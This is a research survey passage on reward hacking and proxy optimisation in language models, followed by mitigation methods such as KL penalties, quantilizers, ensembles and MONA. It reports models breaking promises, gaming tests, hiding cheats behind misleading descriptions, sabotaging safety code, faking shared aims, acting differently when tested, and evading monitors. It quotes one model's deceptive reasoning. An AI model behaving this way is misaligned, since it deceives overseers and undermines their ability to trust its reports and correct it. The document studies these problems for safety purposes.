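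The researchers also tested a more serious conflict than the one over punctuation. An agent had to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its coding task. Before the test, one copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another copy learned the opposite. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

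| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

When the early checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded completion, the odds of a broken promise were about twice as high, a difference in log-odds of about 0.7. For the late checkpoint, they were nearly 70 times as high, a difference of about 4.2.

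The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the same 87 percent rate before it saw any of the documents. Learning that the leadership wanted honesty therefore made little difference as long as the grader seemed to reward something else. The pattern was similar in a second test, where an agent could complete its task only by falsifying reports to a regulator.

In one run, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regarded broken commitments as failures. It then considered how its responses were usually graded, wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor," and made the promise and broke it. The standard reply to Mitchell predicts this behaviour, though the researchers chose the transcript for its clarity. In a run about coding style, the same checkpoint recalled the grader's preference but not the leadership's. The percentages therefore don't show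 how often the model had both preferences in mind and chose between them.

#### How far the result extends

The 87 percent figure should not be read as a rate for models in use, mainly because the model had not had safety training. Companies train models further before release, partly to make them honest. The result also comes from a single training run, and the tasks were short compared with the work agents now do. Training on the documents might have changed more than the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method many times before the measurements became reliable. If the method found nothing in a new model, it would therefore be hard to tell whether the model did not seek reward or had not adopted the beliefs.

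Safety training may not solve the problem either. A model that aims to be honest will give the same answers, and receive the same reward, as a model that aims for reward and correctly predicts that its grader rewards honesty. Training can favour the first model only if the two behave differently somewhere the grader can see.

Højmark and colleagues also collect signs of reward-seeking in Anthropic's models from the company's reports. In about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of being graded, even though the prompt hadn't mentioned grading and the model hadn't written about it. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward in training fell. This is stronger evidence of reward-seeking than awareness alone, because a model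 could represent its grader without using that information.

### What a model learns from exploiting a test

Reward-seeking might be a side effect of training on tests that a model can cheat on. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a broader version of this possibility in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a model information on how to fool coding tests, then trained it on exercises from Anthropic's own training where those tricks worked. One trick made a program stop early with a signal that the testing system counted as success.

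The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious people, and in 12 percent of trials tried to sabotage code for AI safety research. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

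MacDiarmid and colleagues then added a line to the training instructions allowing the model to exploit the tests. The model still cheated almost every time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent. The actions and rewards were much the same as before, so the difference must have come from what the cheating meant under the new instructions. A model that has permission to cheat is doing as it was asked, so rewarding the cheating no longer trains it to defy the people who gave the instructions.

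This supports part of each side's case. The permission could make a difference only because the model took account of what its trainers wanted, so Mitchell seems right to expect that capable systems will understand people. But a model with that understanding could behave very differently depending on its training. The remedy was also incomplete. Højmark and colleagues cite later work in which training with such permission still led to undesirable behaviour in other circumstances.

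Højmark's team also tested whether learning to cheat makes a model more sensitive to its grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that had learned to pass programming exercises by editing the test files. The team taught these models opposite beliefs about whether graders prefer a certain way of building lists in code. The grader's supposed preference changed how often the original gpt-oss-120b used that style by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 points for the version that had learned to cheat.

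The documents never mentioned test files, so the model had apparently learned something broader than the trick. In Kimi K2.5, however, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points, and on one of the four sets of tasks the cheating version showed no clear increase. Redwood's researchers had already noticed that Kimi learned reward-seeking more slowly. Learning to exploit tests can evidently change a model's general attitude to its grader, but the size of the change may differ greatly between two models trained in a similar way.

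### Better behaviour that may depend on being tested

The newest models cheat much less often than their predecessors on some tests, including Gray Swan's. This may be because developers have made the models care more about what users want, or because the models have become better at recognising tests of their honesty.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), reports results from a benchmark that peralice was developing with colleagues. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs on average, and almost never in most environments. The next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30 percent. Fable's accounts of its work were so convincing that peralice at first suspected the grader was wrongly reporting cheats. On closer inspection, peralice found that the model had described its solutions with slightly different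 numbers from those in its code, which hid what the code did.

The researcher then took one environment in which Fable 5.2 did cheat and added a line to the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

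Even without the line, Fable 5.2 cheated less than its predecessor, so telling it about the test doesn't explain all of the improvement, though it may have suspected it was being tested anyway. On a separate programming task with a flawed grader, it exploited the flaw. According to peralice, the model still exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does, and the large improvement is limited to a recognisable kind of situation.

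These findings come from a couple of days' work, which peralice calls "very tentative". The comparison used only one environment, and the post's original title called the model paranoid, a description that peralice later doubted. The added line signals that somebody is watching, but it also makes clear that how the model works matters as well as the result, and either could have affected its behaviour. Hoang's definition only clarified how the model should work, and GPT-6 Astra stopped using the engine, so Fable 5.2 might have responded to the same kind of clarification. Testing a line that asked for honest work without mentioning a benchmark would help to separate the two effects.

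Other evidence makes the less flattering explanation hard to dismiss. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines Anthropic's published audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the audit's transcripts, Anthropic's reviewers judged from the model's internal activity that it had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure was 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. As cheema complains, Anthropic reported little about whether this made the choices better or worse.

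*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, covers experiments in which a model acted covertly more often when researchers removed its remarks about being tested from its reasoning, and less often when they added such remarks. OpenAI also accepts that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment evaluations. In AISI's replays of the July incident, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but also said more often that they were being tested.

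If a model recognises a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, though it would not necessarily behave badly. Records of ordinary work are more informative, because the model has less reason to suspect that someone has arranged the situation. Zhang's sessions date from before the release of Fable 5.2. Repeating the analysis on users' sessions with Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 would show how much of the improvement on tests carries over to real work.

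## Ways to limit optimisation or improve the proxy

Developers who can't write down the true goal, or can't be sure that a system will follow it, can still reduce the harm an imperfect proxy does. Some methods limit how hard the system optimises. Others make the proxy more accurate or more cautious, change what it evaluates, or add a written explanation of what people want. None deals with every mechanism described so far, and each reduces performance or requires more computing or human effort.

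### KL penalties

Developers of language models most often limit optimisation with a KL penalty. Training then maximises

average proxy reward − λ × KL(new policy ‖ base policy),

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose λ is 0.1. Under the best policy for this objective, a response that has become 1,000 times as likely must score 0.69 points more on the proxy than a response whose probability has not changed, because the natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9.

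The KL penalty mainly addresses the extremal effect, by keeping the policy's answers similar to those on which people checked the proxy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) tested it on a chatbot, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The base policy had a true reward of 16.4. Optimising the proxy reduced this to 9.2 without a penalty and raised it to 16.8 with the best KL penalty.

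This fits Gao's finding that a KL penalty works much like early stopping, which also avoids most of the decline. The penalty isn't guaranteed to work when the proxy has a heavy tail, and it doesn't correct errors in answers the base policy already gives.

Choosing λ is also difficult. In Gans's example with three possible outputs, weakening the penalty too far raised the proxy reward but lowered quality, so a developer who saw only the proxy reward would have preferred the worse setting.

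### Quantilizers

An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action will take the one that best exploits the proxy, if it can find that action. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, published a design for a less extreme agent, the *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a post announcing the work, gives the example of an agent that trades shares to make money and whose objective ignores whether it crashes the market.

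A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the trades a competent person might make. It ranks them by proxy score, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its original probability. No action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution. For any kind of harm, therefore,

expected harm ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm under the base distribution.

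With *q* = 0.01, the factor is 100. If one in a million ordinary trading plans would cause a crash, the probability that the quantilizer causes one is at most one in 10,000, even if every such plan is among the top 1 percent. The designer doesn't need to know which plans are dangerous or why the proxy overrates them. The size of the proxy's largest errors doesn't matter either, because even a huge score can't raise a plan's probability by more than a factor of 100.

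The protection depends on harm being rare in the base distribution. If one ordinary plan in 1,000 causes a crash, the quantilizer's chance of causing one is at most 10 percent, but if one in 100 does, it may cause a crash every time. In Gans's example, the overrated output C makes up 2 percent of the base policy's outputs. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would always return C, which has a quality of 0.4. The average quality would be 0.80 with *q* = 0.1 and 0.88 with *q* = 0.5, which is higher than any of the best-of-*n* results.

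The limit also weakens over a series of decisions. An agent that quantilizes each of three steps separately at *q* = 0.01 can make a harmful sequence a million times as likely as it would be without quantilizing. To keep the overall factor at 100, the agent must either rank whole plans instead of individual steps or use a *q* of about 0.22 at each step.

A quantilizer also gives up some performance when the proxy is good. In the earlier example with independent normal errors, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would average a true value of about 1.9, compared with 2.3 for the best of 1,000 candidates. A quantilizer also can't find plans that are much better than anything in the base distribution, which may rule out the tasks people most want a capable system to do. The Goldilocks theorem implies that some moderate amount of pressure can help, but a designer still has to find the right *q*.

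### Penalising changes in the situations a policy reaches

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a definition of reward hacking that would show how much optimisation is safe. Almost no useful proxy meets the strict standard set by Skalse and colleagues, so Laidlaw's team started from the observation that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the goal in behaviour they have seen or imagined.

A proxy is called *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is *r*, where *r* is above zero, across the states and actions that the base policy visits. By this definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for an r-correlated proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The definition excludes objectives that were never reasonable, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. It also makes the base policy's true reward the threshold for hacking. In Gans's example, choosing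 the best of 10 outputs is past the peak in true reward but still beats the base policy, so it doesn't count as hacking, whereas choosing the best of 100 does.

The definition leads to a guarantee. Let σ be the standard deviation of each reward under the base policy. Then

gain in true reward / σ(true) ≥ (1/*r*) × [gain in proxy reward / σ(proxy) − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)].

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. If P and Q are the frequencies with which the new and base policies visit each combination of state and action, it is the sum of P²/Q over all combinations, minus 1. The guarantee assumes that the new policy visits nothing the base policy never visits. It suggests maximising

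proxy reward − σ(proxy) × √(1 − *r*²) × √χ².

In Gans's example, *r* is 0.88 and the penalty's strength is about 0.034. The best policy under this objective returns A about 95 percent of the time and C about 5 percent, for an average quality of 0.87. But calculating *r* requires some knowledge of true quality, which the designer lacks.

#### Why actions are the wrong thing to compare

The usual KL penalty for a language model compares the probabilities that two policies give to actions in the same situation. Over many steps, small differences in these probabilities can lead to very different situations. Suppose that at each of 100 decisions, one policy has a 0.1 percent chance of opening a door to a room it can't leave, and another has a 2 percent chance. The policies are almost identical at any one decision, but by the end the first is in the room about 10 percent of the time and the second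 about 87 percent.

Laidlaw and colleagues describe a controller that gives insulin to a simulated diabetic patient, with a proxy that rewards cheap treatment. If a policy gives slightly less insulin than the base policy each time, its actions stay close to the base policy's, but the patient's blood glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty based on the states visited accounts for this drift. They also proved that almost none of the penalties based only on actions can guarantee a minimum improvement in the true reward.

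They prefer χ² to KL because it penalises rare outputs much more heavily. The policy that exploited a heavy tail in the earlier example has a KL divergence of only about 0.0003 but a χ² divergence of about 100 million.

#### What the experiments found

The table shows the true reward in five test settings. Each figure is the median of five runs with the best penalty strength, and higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

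| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Optimising without a penalty was worse than not optimising in every setting. The new penalty helped most in the glucose task, where penalising actions did not help. It achieved about 85 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward in traffic and glucose, but only 11 percent in the pandemic task. Staying close to the base policy can therefore prevent hacking but still miss most of the possible improvement.

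Penalising states and penalising actions are equivalent for the chatbot, because the conversation ends after its one answer. The difference should matter more for agents that use tools over many steps.

These results use the best penalty strength for each method, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the true reward. A designer who doesn't know it would have to guess the strength. The advantage also depended on the setup. In the traffic task, a χ² penalty on states alone barely improved on the base policy and did worse than a penalty on actions. The method also takes more computation than a KL penalty, because it trains a second neural network alongside the policy to estimate how the visited states have changed.

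### Ensembles of reward models

A developer can try to correct the proxy's errors instead of optimising less. An *ensemble* combines the scores of several reward models. Averaging the scores cancels errors that the models make independently, which reduces the regressional effect. Taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty where the models disagree, also tends to lower the proxy's score for unfamiliar answers.

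Averaging several models helps less when they share more of their errors. In the same example with normal errors and 1,000 candidates, averaging five models with independent errors raises the winner's average true value from about 2.3 to 2.96. If half of each model's error variance is common to all of them, averaging five models raises it only to 2.56, and no number of models could raise it above 2.65.

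In 2023 Thomas Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model, as Gao's team had, and reported that cautious ensembles almost eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-*n* selection. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found the same year that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the members sometimes made the same mistake. Ensembles worked better when each member was trained separately on general text from the start than when the members differed only in the final stage of training. This is expensive because the developer has to train several large models from scratch. Even then, if every rater prefers confident answers, every model trained on their judgements may learn to overrate confidence.

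### Training against the worst plausible reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) considers every reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy, rather than taking the lowest score from a few models. Its method finds the function under which the current policy performs worst, improves the policy's performance under that function, and repeats. This *max-min* training prepares the policy for the least favourable reward function in the set, on the assumption that the set contains the true reward.

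The worst case has a formula. Rescale the proxy so that it averages zero under the base policy and has a standard deviation of one, and let *m* be the new policy's average proxy reward. The gain in true reward, in standard deviations, is then at least

*r* × *m* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − *m*²).

In Gans's example, a policy that always returns A has a true quality of 0.90. Laidlaw's inequality guarantees at least 0.83, and this formula guarantees at least 0.85. For a policy that always returns C, the formula's lower bound of 0.40 equals the true quality.

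Liu and colleagues tested the method on the same five kinds of task as Laidlaw's team. It achieved higher worst-case rewards than Laidlaw's method and was competitive on the true reward. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, they sampled 1,000 possible true rewards at each level of correlation. The max-min policy had the highest average reward and the lowest variance across a wide range of levels. On the chatbot task, an ensemble improved the true reward only slightly over the base policy and had a lower worst-case reward than the max-min policy.

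A better worst-case score is limited evidence that the method works better, because the method trains on that score. Its advantage was less clear on the true reward, which is a more independent test. Some of the benefit also came from extra training of the network that compares visited states, since Laidlaw's method became more robust with the same extra training.

The designer still has to choose *r*. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, which ranged from 0.3 in traffic to 0.9 in the glucose task, but they know of no principled way to choose it. The correlation also doesn't constrain rewards in states the base policy never visits, so the worst possible reward there has no lower limit. They left paths through such states out of their worst-case scores and separately reported how often policies reached those states.

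A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and journey time, with unknown weights. This rules out absurdly pessimistic rewards, and the designer can use the worst-case weights to see which features a policy might be sacrificing. The advantage shrank when the true reward included features missing from training, because caution about the weights of known features doesn't protect the missing ones.

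### Treating the stated reward as evidence

A robot could also take its reward function as a clue to what the designer wants. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *inverse reward design*, which assumes that the designer chose a reward that led to good behaviour in the training environment. For each possible true reward, the robot calculates

probability of the stated reward ∝ exp(β × true reward from optimising the stated one in training),

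where β represents how reliably the designer chooses well. It then uses Bayes' rule to work out which true rewards are likely.

Suppose the designer of a delivery robot tested it on maps with only roads and grass. The stated reward deducts 1 point per square of road and nothing for lava, which the designer never considered. On a new map, the robot can cross either ten squares of road or four squares of lava, and the lava route scores better under the stated reward. But the designer would have chosen the same reward whether lava was harmless or terrible, since the original maps contained none. If the robot assigns equal probability to a penalty of 0 or 100 points per square of lava, the expected penalty for crossing is 200 points, compared with 10 for the road, so it takes the road.

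Inverse reward design addresses omissions from the stated reward and unfamiliar situations. In Hadfield-Menell's experiments, robots that used it to plan cautiously avoided lava that a literal optimiser would have crossed. The same caution would also make a robot avoid a new surface that was safe. If none of the possible true rewards the robot considers penalises lava, it cannot infer such a penalty by reasoning about the designer.

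#### Assistance games

An *assistance game* models a continuing relationship in which a person and a robot try to maximise the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot therefore gains by watching the person, asking questions and accepting correction.

An off switch gives a simple example of the incentive to accept correction. Suppose a robot estimates that a plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to a person and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off has a value of zero. If the robot lets the person decide whether to stop the plan, and the person always judges correctly, the expected value is 6. Even if the person judges wrongly a tenth of the time, the expected value of waiting is 5.

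A confident robot has less reason to wait. If it is 99 percent sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 9.8, but waiting for the same fallible person is worth only 8.9. Acting without waiting would be acceptable if the confidence were justified, but a robot with a wrong model of how people's choices reflect their values may become confident in a false conclusion and override the person who could have corrected it.

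Assistance games also take a lot of computation, because the robot has to plan while considering many possible goals. In 2025, a system called AssistanceZero reduced the number of actions people needed to build structures in Minecraft. This is progress on computation, because the number of possible buildings is enormous, but the assumption that the robot models people correctly is much easier to satisfy in Minecraft than in most of life.

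### Approving actions in advance

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, so an agent can learn to take an early step that is useless in itself but makes a later exploit possible. In 2025 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval* (MONA) to remove this incentive. In MONA, each action is scored on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful it looks for the future, regardless of what happens later.

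Suppose a model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and is rewarded if the program passes. The program has a 60 percent chance of passing careful tests and a 100 percent chance of passing trivial ones, so ordinary training favours trivial tests. MONA instead trains the model on scores from an overseer who reads the tests before the program is written. The overseer can score careful tests 0.9 and trivial tests 0.1, so training favours careful tests.

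Farquhar's team tried MONA on a task of this kind, and in a gridworld where an agent could block a camera to collect reward its designers had not intended. Ordinary training produced multi-step exploits, but MONA did not. The overseers only had to see no good reason for the preparatory steps, without having to detect the exploits themselves.

MONA addresses causal interference that takes several steps. It does not prevent single-step exploits, so the model could still write a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. The overseer must also judge actions by their expected results, because approval based on actual results would restore the incentive to arrange a good-looking outcome.

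The drawback is that the agent won't learn strategies whose value the overseer can't see. AlphaGo learned from the results of games, whereas an expert who scored moves in advance might have marked down Move 37. The loss may be small where people can recognise good preparation, but it could be large in fields where AI systems find ideas no person would have tried.

### Feedback after deployment

Developers can also keep correcting a proxy after a system goes into use. New judgements then cover the situations the system reaches, which reduces the extremal effect. Developers may also learn from complaints about features that the designers left out.

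OpenAI now collects some of this information through automatic monitoring. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, states that the company monitors all outside use of the model with tools for signs of misalignment, which takes significant computing power. The company uses what it finds to add protection and to look for ways to improve alignment.

Feedback comes too late to prevent irreversible harm. It also misses faults that users can't see, such as the booking assistant's false confirmations. The GPT-4o episode showed that users' approval can also be a poor guide. Any checker that developers add to training becomes part of the proxy, so the system may learn to satisfy the checker as well.

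### Writing down the spirit of an instruction

Developers increasingly write long documents that explain how a model should interpret its instructions, so that it acts sensibly in cases that neither a reward function nor the user's request covers. These documents mainly address instructions that leave things out and models that read them too literally. Anthropic's researchers took a different approach when they wrote training instructions that permitted the model to exploit tests. This limited how far the habit spread but did not remove the exploit.

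#### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models must go beyond interpreting specific instructions and understand people's intentions and values, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Treating instructions as signals of what people value resembles inverse reward design, except that the model must infer those values from a written explanation instead of a formula.

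The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec has five values. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and the other four are minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new section on how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what a person wants. A *chain of command* settles which instructions apply when they conflict. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

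A model can also do harm by reading too much into a request. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against following instructions only literally, but also against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user asks for help with an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret sending it, but it should not treat its prediction as the user's decision. In an earlier explanation of its approach, OpenAI wrote that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and not one that models should pursue on their own. This approach limits the damage when a model is wrong about what people want, but it also means the model will sometimes carry out a bad instruction after warning about it.

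Several additions deal with loopholes that earlier examples exposed. Models should not get round a prohibition by delegating the forbidden action or doing it indirectly, as Arbital's imaginary AI did when it paid others to drug people. They should also treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. An agent that wrongly believed a target was simulated would still have a reason to leave it alone.

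Mowshowitz welcomes the attention to both the letter and the spirit of instructions, but objects that many of the new examples give little guidance for cases where the values conflict, because several principles already settle the answers. Mowshowitz also regrets that OpenAI moved its rule about controlling side effects to a level that users can override, although this may change little in practice.

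OpenAI's revised Spec is not evidence that its models follow it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters, relays OpenAI's statement that its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec and that the company is exploring new training methods. Training still needs some way to score whether a response fits the Spec, and a model could learn what the scorer accepts instead of what the Spec means.

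#### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. The draft requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that the code counts any violation as a failure and forbids models from resisting correction or shutdown. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called the Hugging Face attack "a warning shot".

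A rule against shortcuts is useful when an honest attempt would fail. Under such a rule, a coding agent facing a faulty test would report the fault instead of altering its program to pass. If the rule is enforced through scoring, its effect depends on how often the grader detects violations. Suppose an agent has a 20 percent chance of completing a task honestly and a 90 percent chance with a forbidden shortcut. If success scores 1 and a detected violation scores 0, the shortcut has the higher expected score unless the grader catches more than about 78 percent of violations. If a detected violation scores −5 instead, the grader has to catch only about 12 percent.

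A harsh penalty may lead a model to refuse useful work whenever it is unsure what the rules allow. Microsoft planned to use the code in training only after six weeks of public comment, so the draft came with no results. The draft does establish that the company would rather a model leave a task undone than break a rule to finish it.

#### What OpenAI changed in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, eight weeks before it revised the Model Spec, so the model's results don't test the new text. OpenAI attributes the model's better alignment to changes ranging from the mix of data in its initial training to the way it graded the model during reinforcement learning. Its overview gives no further detail and no separate result for either change, so outsiders can't tell which of them helped.

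OpenAI reports that Astra respects security boundaries and the limits of its tasks better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given the company's coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. Because this sample is large and made up of ordinary tasks, it is better evidence about everyday work than a small set of artificial puzzles.

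However, flags only cover what a monitor detects, and OpenAI also found that Astra is harder to monitor. It can control its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 cases. If Astra received 40 flags, it could have misbehaved 50 times with the same detection rate, or 100 times with half that rate.

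OpenAI emphasises that the evasion occurred mostly when testers asked for it, and that it found no sign of reasoning hidden in a secret code. So some real improvement seems likely, at least on the kind of work in the simulation, though AISI's security tests of Astra suggested the opposite. Researchers could find out how much of the fall in flags was real by planting a known number of violations in each model's records and measuring how many the monitor catches, although planted violations may be easier to spot than a model's own.
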